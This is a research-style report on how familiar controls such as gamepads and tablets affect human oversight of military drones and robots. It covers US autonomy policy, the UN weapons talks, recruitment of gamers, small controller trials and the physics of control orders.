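# How Familiar Controls Affect Human Oversight of Military Robots

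## What operators of military robots do, and what oversight asks of them

Military robots are aircraft, ground vehicles and boats that carry no crew. Most have a remote operator who moves the machine, looks through its cameras and, if it carries a weapon, decides or helps decide when to use it. The operator's interface is sometimes a purpose-built console, but often it is a game controller, phone or tablet of a kind that recruits already own.

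Designers have long wanted controls that soldiers can learn quickly. At a 2004 workshop that the US Army Research Laboratory supported, one stated goal was a control unit that nonexpert soldiers could exchange "with a minimum of practice", according to the National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005). A robot that a soldier can learn to steer in an afternoon is useful, but easy controls may leave that soldier either better or worse able to judge what the robot should do. Which of these is true becomes a pressing question once the robot is armed or its software starts to suggest targets.

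### One mission, from launch to strike

In a hypothetical mission, an infantry company has taken mortar fire from somewhere beyond a village, and an operator launches a small drone carrying one munition. For the first minute she flies it by hand, climbing over a tree line and correcting for the wind. This is teleoperation, which means steering a machine from a distance through continuous commands. Nearly everything she does in that minute is a control task, meaning a task that makes the machine move, look or shoot as intended.

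Once the drone is past the trees, the operator draws a search area on her tablet and the drone flies the pattern on its own. She has switched to supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for automated machines, watches them and steps in when needed. She now has little to do by hand, but she still has judgement tasks, which involve deciding whether the machine should do something, including whether its advice or its target is right. She already performed one when she chose to search the road rather than the village.

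Eight minutes in, the software draws a box around a pickup truck and labels it a mortar carrier. Software like this, called a decision-support system, recommends an identification or an action, which a person may accept or reject. The operator swings the camera round to look into the truck bed. Moving the camera is a control task, but she does it for a judgement task, which is to work out whether the long shapes in the truck are mortar tubes or irrigation pipes, and who is standing nearby. Her commander, watching the same picture, authorises the strike. As she lines up the crosshair, a motorcycle turns onto the road. She has perhaps three seconds to hold the crosshair steady, which is a control task, and to decide whether to wait, which is a judgement task.

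She can do one well and the other badly. She may hit the truck dead centre and kill a farmer, or identify the mortar correctly and miss it. A trial in which recruits fly straighter with a gamepad is evidence about control tasks, but not about whether they would have noticed the pipes.

Automation has been moving operators from steering to watching for decades. Charles Shoemaker of the Army Research Laboratory told the 2004 workshop that, in roughly 600 kilometres of test runs, experimental ground vehicles covered 93 per cent of the distance autonomously at one site and 96 per cent at an urban one. Human interventions lasted one to three minutes. According to the workshop's summary, operators act at different times as controllers, monitors and supervisors, and each role places different demands on perception, movement and thought. An interface that suits short periods of manual control may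 not help operators during the longer periods of watching.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers often describe the operator as in, on or out of the loop. With a human *in* the loop, the drone keeps its munition until the operator approves the strike. With a human *on* the loop, the machine goes ahead unless somebody stops it. The tablet might show the target and a ten-second countdown, and the drone would fire if the operator did nothing. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody approves or can cancel the individual attack. The company would send the drone over the ridge to strike whatever its software classed as a mortar carrier.

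American policy makes similar distinctions. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. That category includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can override. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. If the company set its drone to attack any truck of a certain type, the operator would not have selected the target in the directive's sense, even though she had typed in the description.

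The semi-autonomous category depends on intended use, so it can also cover weapons that are able to act autonomously. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that some such weapons are in service as semi-autonomous ones only because policy, rather than a technical limit, keeps their operators in the loop.

Knowing where a person stands in relation to the loop reveals little about what that person does. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) connect the image of the loop to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who distinguished teleoperation from supervisory control. His diagram showed a real circuit, in which information came in from sensors and instructions went back out to the parts that moved the machine. They argue that a system that recommends decisions has no such return path, and that saying it has a "human in the loop"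 can make a nominal check look like a safeguard. They would ask instead what the person can see, when she can intervene and whether her intervention has any effect.

A review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of humans and AI performed worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses appeared in decision tasks. Combining them helped when the AI was no better than the human and hurt when the AI was better. So an approval button does not by itself improve a decision, and the reviewer may have less to add as the software becomes more capable.

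### What "familiar" can mean

Interface familiarity is how far an operator already knows a control from earlier use, whether of the device, the screen layout or the system itself. In discussions of military robots the word "familiar" covers at least three situations:

- The operator knows the device from civilian life, as with a gamepad or a phone.
- The control takes little effort, as when she taps a point on a map and the drone works out the flying. Strictly this is ease, since a complete newcomer might manage it.
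- The operator has used this particular system for a long time. After five hundred hours even an awkward console is familiar.

Gamepads, map interfaces and long experience with a system may each affect an operator's judgement differently. A gamepad may let a recruit control a robot without thinking about her hands, but it may also carry over habits from games. Tapping on a map spares her from flying a drone by hand, but it also removes some of the information she would get from flying, such as whether it is windy. Long use can teach an operator where a system tends to fail, which civilian practice cannot, but a long run without failures can also teach her to stop looking for them. Experiments on gamepads should therefore not be treated as evidence about the effects of experience, or vice versa.

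The 2004 workshop raised another difficulty. Simple interfaces reduce confusion, and standard ones can help, but an operator who uses the same layout on several robots may not develop a separate mental model (a working picture of how a machine behaves) for each. This can lead to errors, because she may assume that she knows how a robot behaves when she is only familiar with its screen.

### Attention and trust

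Researchers who study judgement tasks rely on a handful of terms, all of which apply to the operator and her truck.

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The operator perceives the motorcycle, understands that it is heading for the truck, and anticipates that it will be inside the blast area when the munition lands. She can fail at any of these steps. Wilson and colleagues point to older aviation research that raised the concern that when automation takes over acting or monitoring, information goes to the machine instead of the person, who may then have to step in without knowing what is happening.

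Automation bias is relying on automation more than its accuracy warrants. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when the operator accepts the label "mortar carrier" although the pipes are visible on her screen. An error of omission is missing something the automation failed to flag, as when the software marks no people near the truck and she overlooks two standing in plain view beside a wall. An operator can make either error without being careless in the ordinary sense.

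People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting machine advice they should have followed. Rejecting all of the software's advice is no better oversight than accepting all of it. For example, an operator who saw a false alarm yesterday might dismiss today's correct warning that a vehicle is an ambulance, and so make a worse decision than if she had followed the software.

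Oversight requires calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Imagine that the software labels vehicles correctly 95 times in 100 on open ground at noon, but 60 times in 100 under trees at dusk. An operator with calibrated trust would check the labels more carefully at dusk. To do so, she has to know that the difference exists, and she can't learn that from a tablet that shows the same box in both conditions.

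One measure of oversight is the catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous machine proposals that the human reviewer stops. A reviewer who rejected every proposal would have a perfect catch rate, so evaluators also need to measure the share of sound proposals the reviewer stops.

### Meaningful human control

The best-known attempt to turn such concerns into a standard for weapons is meaningful human control, the disputed idea that a person must understand, and be able to influence, a weapon's use of force. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems, and within a year it was a central theme of UN discussions (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*). The term does not appear in existing international humanitarian law and has no generally agreed definition. The United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

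The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a firmer theoretical basis in 2018, drawing on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under that theory, people are responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is, in a relevant sense, their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions for systems made up of people and machines.

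*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If pipes in the truck are a reason not to fire, their presence must be able to stop the strike. *Tracing* requires that the outcome can be followed back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and recognises their moral responsibility for its effects.

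Neither condition requires a person to steer the drone. The operator could fly the whole mission by hand and still not meet the tracing condition, if neither she nor anyone else involved understood how poorly the software identifies vehicles at dusk. A drone that flies itself could satisfy both conditions if its users know its limits and their objections take effect. Liu and Xu observe that a design which prevents human decisions from taking effect undermines meaningful human control, even when the person has formal authority. They also cite work by Boardman and Butcher that makes adequate time part of the standard, which an operator with three seconds to assess a motorcycle would struggle to meet.

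### What the Pentagon requires

The United States uses its own phrase in Directive 3000.09, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it. Some flexibility may be justified, because operators defending a ship from a missile salvo have less time to deliberate than those deciding whether to strike a single parked truck. But it also makes it hard to show that a particular design fails to meet the requirement.

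The directive is more concrete about the interface. So that operators can make "informed and appropriate decisions" about targets, the interface must:

- be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by showing clearly which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform;
- give transparent feedback on the system's status;
- provide clear procedures for switching system functions on and off.

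The 2023 text added the example about who performs which action. The Department of Defense's earlier text (2012) required only that the interface be readily understandable, and it called for "traceable" rather than "transparent" feedback. Another 2023 clause calls for technologies and data sources that are transparent to relevant personnel and that they can audit and explain. Paul Scharre, in annotations for the think tank CNAS (2023), linked that clause to the rise of deep learning, whose workings are often hard to explain.

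The armed services must also certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgement. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, officials must verify before fielding that the interface, doctrine and training together have been shown to let operators exercise that judgement. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need that senior review, and the directive does not cover unarmed platforms or manually guided munitions. An explosive drone that a soldier steers into its target by hand may therefore fall outside the interface clause.

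These requirements are mostly about comprehension. The interface clause doesn't specify what share of errors operators must catch, or require a test with deliberately wrong targets. An interface could meet all three and still lead a tired operator to approve whatever appeared on it.

The directive's wording may soon change, or may have changed already. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. That month, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rapid revision, including that it could limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgement. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee that stresses human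 judgement but also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. In early September, *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, described the update as still to come, with the 90 days ending that week. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest that can be quoted with confidence.

### The UN talks of November 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and its 128 parties make decisions by consensus. Their review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, although the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference gave a group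 of governmental experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Accounts differ slightly on who was responsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, blames Russia, while JURIST also names the United States. Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, gives the most detailed account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He says both countries had been cutting the text for days, and in the last hours Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". By 3:30 a.m. that word was gone, along with a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross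 (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate and continues to press for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

For now, what an operator must understand about her weapon and what she must be able to stop depend largely on her country's policy and the design of her interface.

### Two rival hypotheses

Under the freed-attention hypothesis, an operator who has to think less about the controls can give more attention to the scene, such as a truck bed, people by a wall or a motorcycle. Easy controls should then raise the catch rate, especially when flying is hard. Under the lowered-scrutiny hypothesis, the effort of controlling the drone helps keep the operator engaged. If she could direct it by tapping and approve a strike with one more tap, she would look less closely and approve sooner, and the catch rate would fall.

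Both hypotheses could be true of different people, or of the same person at different points in the mission. A recruit flying in gusting wind may need as much relief as possible, while a supervisor who has watched a faultless search pattern for an hour may need something to do. The three kinds of familiarity complicate this further, because a known device might free attention while long experience with a reliable system might dull it. Distinguishing between the hypotheses requires experiments in which the machine is sometimes wrong and researchers count how often the operator notices. Flying scores are not enough, because the drone flies well under either hypothesis.

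## Game controllers and tablets: why armies use them and how operators perform

Both hypotheses assume that a familiar control takes less of an operator's attention. Armies have acted on this assumption for nearly two decades. They buy game controllers because the devices are cheap, easy to replace and quick to learn, and some now also look for recruits who grew up with them. But most of the evidence behind these choices concerns control tasks, and the trials that compare controllers directly are small.

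### From submarine masts to missile launchers

The best-known example is on the US Navy's Virginia-class submarines, which have two camera masts instead of a periscope tube. A sailor turns the cameras with a handset while the crew watch the picture on screens. The first handset was modeled on helicopter joysticks. When the Navy asked a group of petty officers and young sailors what would improve their lives, they complained that the handset was awkward and hard to learn, according to Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! Saved $38,000 with Xbox control*. In 2017 the Navy announced that it would replace the handset with an Xbox 360 controller. The old control unit cost about $38,000 and the new one about $30.

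Lockheed Martin, which developed the replacement with the Navy, said that sailors in its laboratory worked out the Xbox controller on their own within minutes, while the joystick required hours of training. The Daily World's *Navy's most advanced submarines will soon be using Xbox controllers* reported that comparison, and journalists have repeated it since. The claim is a contractor's account of its own test, and it concerns pointing a camera. Learning to turn the mast within minutes may not make a sailor any better at telling a trawler from a patrol boat.

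Supply mattered as well as training. The assistant navigator of one submarine told The Daily World that the joystick fitted only his class of boat, while he could buy an Xbox controller in any video game shop in the world. The Express Tribune's *US Navy's newest attack submarine maneuvered by Xbox controller* quotes the commander of the *Colorado*, the first submarine to use the Xbox controller, as saying that "young sailors report to the submarine knowing how to use it". Later boats of the class also received the controller. According to SlashGear's *5 Weapons & Vehicles The US Military Operates With XBOX Controllers*, it is unclear whether the Navy still uses it.

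On land, bomb-disposal teams were early users. An Army photograph from August 2011 shows a technician in eastern Afghanistan steering a robot with an Xbox controller (Task & Purpose, March 2023, *The US military will fight the next big war*). Marines drive NMESIS, a truck-mounted launcher for anti-ship missiles, with a handset shaped like a gamepad. Soldiers training on M-SHORAD, an air-defence turret on an armoured vehicle, operate its tracking system with what looks like an Xbox controller. In Ukraine, soldiers have run a machine-gun turret from a Steam Deck, a handheld games console (Keller, 2023, *Ukrainian soldiers are using video game controllers to operate machine gun turrets*). The US Navy now uses Xbox-style controllers to fire anti-drone lasers on some of its ships, including in the Strait of Hormuz (Morales, 2026, *US Navy uses Xbox-style controllers to fire anti-drone lasers deployed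 on ships*).

Some forces prefer a gamepad built for the field. *Military systems controlled by game-style unit* (McHale and Moss, 2013) describes the Freedom of Movement Control Unit, a rugged handset with two small joysticks, two triggers, a four-way switch and ten push buttons. Buyers can add dead man switches, which stop the machine if the operator lets go. The Army and Marine Corps have used the handset, and it has also controlled the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter. Customers can choose what each switch does, which is convenient for engineers but can cause trouble for operators who move between systems.

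Peter Singer, a fellow at the think tank New America who has also consulted on the *Call of Duty* games, told Task & Purpose that games companies spent millions of dollars on an easy-to-learn interface and then spent years teaching it to the young people whom the military recruits, so "the training is basically already done". He also warned that if the next generation grows up with a different kind of controller, the armed forces will have bought a lot of equipment designed around habits that recruits no longer have.

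Even systems that suit gamers require training. In November 2025 Polish, Romanian and American troops learned to use Merops, which sends small interceptor drones after attack drones. An American sergeant said it was very intuitive for "our younger kids" as long as they were good with an Xbox controller. The troops had trained for about 20 days, according to AFP's *NATO trials new anti-drone defences to ward off Russia* (2025), while the U.S. Army's *NATO allies demonstrate counter-UAS capability during live-fire demonstration in Poland* (2025) describes a two-week course. Both are far longer than the few minutes in the submarine story, presumably because the troops also had to learn the system's radar, other sensors and interception tactics. Merops can also use artificial intelligence to target enemy drones, so the gamepad may be only part of why it feels easy to use.

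### Recruiting gamers

Russia has gone furthest in recruiting people who already have the hand skills. In January 2026 its Defence Ministry began a recruitment drive for the Unmanned Systems Forces, a new branch for air, ground and sea drones. Long War Journal's *Russian military launches recruitment drive for drone units* (2026) describes an advertisement in which a young man swaps a computer game for drone pilots' goggles. In *'Colossal' pressure*, Sebastian and Krebs found a video that began "You were told you were wasting time on video games" and promised a place where that experience would be valuable. Several posts they saw offered priority to gamers or e-sports players.

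IStories' *Russia Aims to Recruit 80,000 Contract Soldiers for Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) cites military documents that set a target of 78,800 recruits for Russia's drone forces by the end of the year. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, put the existing Russian drone force at about 80,000 and the plan for 2026 at 165,500, an increase roughly consistent with that target.

All this is weak evidence that gamers make better operators. According to Long War Journal, the ministry's list of preferred backgrounds includes flying drones, building model aircraft, electronics and service in reconnaissance units, but not gaming. Recruiters who want young men have a reason to talk about games whether or not the skills transfer. They also have other ways to persuade students. One university in Vladivostok offered students at least 5.5 million roubles, about $68,000, for the first year,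 according to Reuters' *Russia woos students for its drone forces in Ukraine* (2026). Students told Sebastian and Krebs that universities were pressing those who had fallen behind to sign up or face expulsion.

By the summer the campaign had moved into schools and colleges, where students could try out drone controls on simulators. One recruit, a programming student, said that military video games had got him interested in drones, according to The Insider's *There's no catch* (2026). *Russia's military drone industry is cultivating its next generation of recruits* (Antonova, 2026) describes much younger Russians training in children's clubs run by the country's drone-racing federation, where some coaches say openly that their students go to war once they have learned the trade. These children gain a different kind of familiarity from the gamers because they practise on drones themselves rather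 than on a similar handset.

Other countries are also interested, though less aggressively. In October 2026, military personnel from ten countries, including Japan, Britain and the United States, met in Sunderland for the first International Defence Esports Games. Drone piloting was one of the four events, alongside a shooting game, car football and motor racing, according to the Japanese broadcaster FNN's *世界の軍隊がeスポーツに注目 ゲーム技能を国を守る力へ* (2026). Before the event, the UK government quoted a British general as saying that Ukraine and other conflicts had shown the value of gaming technology in training drone operators.

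That month, the Pentagon was looking for more than 100 pilots to test whether its unreleased combat drones suit people who are not experts. Five months of flying experience could be enough to qualify. The principle behind the search was that "a drone that only performs well in an expert's hands isn't ready", according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Only five months of flying experience could get you a spot*. This is a sensible test, but it only covers how well people perform a control task.

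### How practice frees attention

The usual account of practised skill comes from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied the operators of power plants and other complex systems. In a 1983 paper he classified their behaviour as skill-based, rule-based or knowledge-based.

Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious control. The drone operator corrects for a gust of wind before she could report noticing it. In rule-based behaviour, a familiar cue triggers a stored instruction, such as turning for home when the battery warning lights up. The operator uses knowledge-based behaviour when neither habit nor rule fits the situation. She then has to keep a goal in mind, think about how things work and reason her way to an action, as when she tries to decide whether the shapes in the truck are mortar tubes or irrigation pipes.

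These kinds of behaviour take very different amounts of attention. A recruit with an unfamiliar joystick may have to reason about the flying itself, remembering which way the aircraft is facing, working out which lever will turn it and guessing how far to push. Meanwhile, she can't give the truck much thought. After enough practice, the same movements become automatic, meaning they need little attention and start almost by themselves when the right cue appears.

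Not all practice has this effect. In experiments that Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin published in 1977, volunteers searched displays for target letters, and practice made the search automatic only when the same cue always called for the same response. In one condition, a letter that served as a target never appeared as a distractor. After long practice the volunteers searched quickly, and the number of letters they had to look for or look through made little difference. In another condition, letters kept switching between the two roles, and even long practice did not make the search automatic.

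Console games provide a lot of that consistent practice. In most shooting games, the left stick moves the player and the right stick turns the view. Someone who has played for ten years has made those movements an enormous number of times, and can draw on that practice when operating a robot that responds to the sticks in the same way. This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect gamepads to free attention.

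But this is only half of the freed-attention hypothesis. Automatic steering frees the operator's attention without directing it to anything. She might use it to study the truck bed, but her mind might also wander, or her commander might notice that she has spare capacity and give her a second drone to fly.

Rasmussen's scheme also does not exactly match the distinction between control and judgement. Flying through a broken window is a control task, but it may take all the thought an operator has. Identifying a vehicle is a judgement task, but an operator who has looked at hundreds of them may do it at a glance, using a rule such as "long tubes in a truck bed mean a mortar". This is efficient when the rule is right, but irrigation pipes would also fit the rule, and an experienced operator might never do the slower reasoning needed to tell them from a mortar. Practice can therefore make judgements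 automatic as well as movements, which does not always improve oversight.

### When a habit fits the wrong machine

Automatic movements can lead to errors that the psychologist James Reason called slips in *Human Error* (1990). A person makes a slip when they have a good plan but do something else, often because a stronger habit has taken over. Reason distinguished this from a mistake, which is carrying out a bad plan. Somebody who means to stop at a shop on the way home but drives straight past it has made a slip.

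Such slips tend to happen when people are doing something well practised, in a familiar setting, while thinking about something else. The risk is greatest when the plan requires them to depart from their usual routine. This is a problem for the freed-attention hypothesis, because an operator who works the controls by habit while she concentrates on the scene is in almost exactly this situation. If she follows a habit from another machine, she is less likely to notice in time.

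Suppose she has spent a month with a surveillance robot on which the right trigger zooms the camera. Her unit then gives her an armed robot with the same handset, on which the right trigger fires. She sees the truck, correctly decides that she needs a closer look, and squeezes the trigger. She may have killed the people in the truck, even though her judgement was sound and the robot worked as designed. The danger comes from combining a common handset with controls that each customer can reassign. The National Research Council workshop raised a similar worry about shared layouts, but the consequences here are deadlier.

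Earlier learning can also make a new task harder from the start, which psychologists call negative transfer. In the most common layout for hobby drone transmitters, pushing the left stick forward adds power, so the aircraft climbs. In a shooting game, the same movement makes the player walk forward. The right stick tilts the drone, but a gamer expects it to turn the view. A new pilot who has played for years has to suppress her old responses before she can learn the new ones, and meanwhile she has less attention for the scene than the familiar handset would suggest.

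Such habits can be stubborn. In Schneider and Shiffrin's work, volunteers completed 2,100 trials with one set of consonants as targets and another as distractors, then had to search with the two sets swapped. They needed nearly 1,000 more trials just to get back to their original beginner level. Searching for letters is very different from flying, so these figures should not be applied to drone pilots. But the experiment shows that a reversed habit can be worse than no habit, so a control that looks familiar but behaves differently may be harder to learn than one the operator has never seen.

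Designers who borrow the shape of a gamepad therefore also have to make its sticks and triggers do what gamers expect, and do the same thing on every system a soldier is likely to use. Where that is impossible, a control that can fire a weapon should at least feel different from one that moves a camera.

### Trials with gamepads, joysticks and tablets

Researchers have compared controllers directly, though rarely with many people. For *Scalability of robotic controllers* (2008), Pettitt, Redden and Carstens asked 15 soldiers at Fort Benning, Georgia, to operate a PackBot, a small tracked robot, in the summer of 2007. Twelve were officer candidates and three came from an infantry headquarters company. After training, each soldier drove the same course with three controllers and carried out other tasks, such as surveillance with the robot's arm.

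The first controller was the largest, and each of its controls did one thing. The second had about as many single-purpose controls in a smaller and differently arranged unit. The third had the fewest controls, but each had several functions. The Army wanted to know how far it could shrink a handset that soldiers have to carry. The drawback of shrinking it as the third design does is that the operator must remember which of a button's functions is active. The same press can have different results, so the design lacks the consistency that made responses automatic in the letter experiments.

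Pettitt and colleagues combined performance data with observers' notes and questionnaires. They also asked the soldiers before training how intuitive each controller seemed. This let them compare first impressions with performance on the course. The comparison is useful because armies often choose equipment partly for its initial appeal to soldiers.

After using each controller, the soldiers filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task felt, including its mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. Workload is the measure in this literature most closely connected to the freed-attention hypothesis, because an easier control should leave the operator feeling less burdened. But a low score would fit the lowered-scrutiny hypothesis just as well, because an operator who has stopped looking carefully will also report that the work was easy.

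*General Overview of the Use of SUGV and Centralized Controllers* (Pomranky, Kovach and Winslow, 2009) describes a field exercise held a year later at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in which soldiers used two tablet-based controllers, one with joysticks mounted at its sides and the other with an ordinary game controller. Only four soldiers took part, two with each type, which the researchers said was too few for statistical tests. The soldiers with the joystick tablet drove the PackBot, while the other two watched its video and marked up images but could not drive it. The exercise therefore can't show which control was better.

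Recruits who are familiar with tablets may still struggle to use them in the field. The joystick tablet's screen was nearly useless in bright sunlight, and soldiers could not press its buttons while wearing heavy winter gloves or chemical protective clothing. On the other tablet, drop-down menus were extremely difficult to use unless the touch screen was very well calibrated. Touch screens have improved a great deal since 2008, but soldiers still have to use them in gloves and bright sunlight.

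The training for that exercise included something close to a judgement task. To show that they were proficient, operators had to complete an obstacle course and identify possible roadside bombs along it. The trainers used this only to decide who was ready. With more soldiers and the same job for everyone, it could also have shown whether one controller helped soldiers spot more bombs than the other, which the later studies did not examine.

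The clearest result in favour of the gamepad comes from *Comparing The Performance, Workload, And Usability Of A Gamepad And Joystick* (Rupp, Oppold and McConnell, 2013), a University of Central Florida study. It compared an Xbox controller with a combination of joystick and keyboard on easy and difficult versions of a complex task. People made smaller tracking errors with the Xbox controller, meaning they stayed closer to what they were supposed to follow. They also reported a lower workload and rated the gamepad as slightly more usable, but these differences were only trends.

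Rupp and colleagues did not find that the gamepad's advantage depended on the difficulty of the task. Under the freed-attention hypothesis, a familiar control helps by saving attention, so the gamepad's advantage should grow when the task is harder and attention is scarcer. The researchers thought more practice with the interfaces might have revealed a difference, and they planned another study to test this. For now, the result is weak evidence against the hypothesis, or at least does not support it.

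It is also hard to know how much of the advantage came from familiarity. With a gamepad, operators can reach every control without moving their hands, but with a joystick and keyboard they have to reach between two devices. Somebody who had never seen either might therefore do better with the gamepad too. To isolate familiarity, researchers would have to test both experienced gamers and people who have barely played on each interface, and see whether the gamers gained more from switching to the gamepad.

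### The Armaments Center's comparison of eight controllers

The most detailed recent comparison comes from the US Army's Armaments Center, which develops weapons and ammunition. *Warfighter Systems Integration of Robotic Combat Vehicle Controllers* (Cheng, 2025), presented in March 2025, describes a laboratory study of controllers for robotic combat vehicles, which are uncrewed vehicles that can carry guns. Cheng wanted to know which controllers worked best and which ones soldiers preferred. Cheng noted as background that today's soldiers grew up with different game controllers from people born in the 1960s and 1970s.

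Twenty active-duty soldiers took part, 18 men and two women, with an average age of just under 24 and about four years of service. All were infantry, and three had deployed. They worked at crew stations in a laboratory. In the driving task, they steered a vehicle through an obstacle course that tested turns and speed control. In the gunnery task, they had to hit 20 stationary targets that appeared one at a time at random distances. The study covered eight controllers, coded C1 to C8. Soldiers used three of them only for driving, one only for gunnery, and four for both. Afterwards, they ranked the controllers from best to worst for each task.

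| Task | Measure | Differences between controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Gunnery | Time to defeat all targets | C3 faster than C8 |
| Gunnery | Rounds fired | None that were statistically significant |
| Driving | Time to complete the course | C3 and C5 faster than C4 |
| Driving | Collisions | Fewer with C3 and C7 than with C1 and C4 |

For gunnery, the soldiers preferred C8 but were faster with C3. Cheng concluded that what soldiers say about a new technology may directly contradict how well they perform with it.

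The result is more persuasive because the soldiers' speed with C3 seems to have come from better control, not simply from hurrying. Soldiers can often hit a target sooner by firing more and aiming less, but they did not fire significantly more rounds with C3 than with the other controllers. In the driving task, C3 was among the controllers with faster times and fewer collisions.

Some of these differences could still be due to chance. The two gunnery measures each allow 10 comparisons between pairs of the five controllers, and the three driving measures (Cheng also recorded average speed) each allow 21 between pairs of the seven, making 83 in all. If there were no real differences and nobody had corrected for the number of comparisons, about four would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. The gunnery chart also marks results at a looser threshold of 9 per cent. C3 did well on three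 measures, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but all three come from the same 20 soldiers. It is safer to say that C3 did well than that it is the best controller, especially since the driving results do not separate it from C2, C6 or C7.

The study also does not settle whether armies should buy gamepads. Cheng reported the results by code number, and they show a difference between particular devices. The study was not designed to test how the soldiers' gaming history affected their scores. The soldiers may have liked C8 because it resembled something they had at home, was comfortable or felt precise, and each explanation would have different implications for interface familiarity.

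Even so, the gap between liking a control and performing well with it weakens much of the case armies make in public. That case relies largely on testimony from users who call a control intuitive, like the sergeant who trained on Merops, or find it easy on the first try, like the sailors in Lockheed's laboratory. Cheng's soldiers had a better basis for an opinion than most users, because they had fired at the same kind of targets with several controllers, yet as a group they still favoured one they were slower with. They would probably find it even harder to tell whether a controller made them less careful about what they shot at, because a gunner can see when she has missed, but an operator who failed to notice a farmer beside a truck may never find out.

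The gunnery task could not have revealed such a failure, because every object that appeared was a valid target. A soldier who fired at everything immediately would have made no errors of judgement and might have had the fastest time. The driving task similarly required soldiers to get round the course, not to decide whether the vehicle ought to be there. Time, collisions and rounds fired are good measures of whether a robot moves and shoots as its operator intends, but measuring how often operators catch mistakes requires a task that includes mistakes to catch.

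Researchers could add it without designing an entirely new experiment. Some of the 20 targets could be civilians, friendly vehicles or objects that the software had labelled wrongly, and the researchers could count how often soldiers using each controller held their fire, as well as how often they wrongly spared a real target. If soldiers were both quicker and more discriminating with a familiar controller, that would support the freed-attention hypothesis, whereas if they were quicker but shot more of the wrong things, that would support the other hypothesis. Cheng recommended making follow-up studies more realistic by including tired soldiers, more lifelike targets and sensory conflict, which arises when the movement on an operator's screen does not match what her body feels.

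## Easy controls that rely on hidden automation

A familiar handset is only part of what makes a robot easy to control. Software between the thumbstick and the motors can let a beginner learn within minutes to fly an aircraft that most people could not fly unaided. When something fails, the operator may lose the software's help just as she has to take over, leaving her with only her own skill.

### Position, rate and acceleration

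Let *x* be the machine's position, *u* how far the operator pushes the stick, and *k* the sensitivity of the control. Designers can connect the stick to the machine in three basic ways:

- **Position control**, *x = ku*. The machine goes to a place that matches the stick and stays there, much as a cursor follows a mouse.
- **Rate control**, *dx/dt = ku*. The stick sets the speed, and the machine keeps moving until the operator lets the stick return to the centre.
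- **Acceleration control**, *d²x/dt² = ku*. The stick sets how quickly the speed changes. Centring it leaves the machine coasting, so stopping takes a push the other way.

An operator's input sets a machine's position in zero-order control, its velocity in first-order control, and its acceleration in second-order control. A small drone with four rotors moves sideways by tilting, and the tilt sets its acceleration, so a pilot without software help faces at least second-order control.

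Suppose the operator wants to move her drone ten metres to the right and stop. Under position control, she moves the stick to the position that matches the new location and waits. Under rate control, with a top speed of 2 metres per second, she holds the stick fully to the right for five seconds and lets go. Under acceleration control, at 2 metres per second squared and ignoring air resistance, she pushes right for about 2.2 seconds, pushes left for the same time, and then centres the stick.

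Suppose she reacts half a second late. Under position control the drone still stops in the right place, and under rate control it goes one metre too far. Under acceleration control it stops about five metres too far, because it gains speed for the extra half second and then needs longer to brake. Near a building, an overshoot that long could cause a crash.

The three controls also differ in how far the drone lags behind the stick. If the operator moves the stick smoothly from side to side, a position-controlled drone moves in step with it, while a rate-controlled drone runs a quarter of a cycle behind. An acceleration-controlled drone runs half a cycle behind, so it is at the far left when the stick is at the far right. The operator has to act on where the drone will be, because its current position is little help in deciding how to move the stick.

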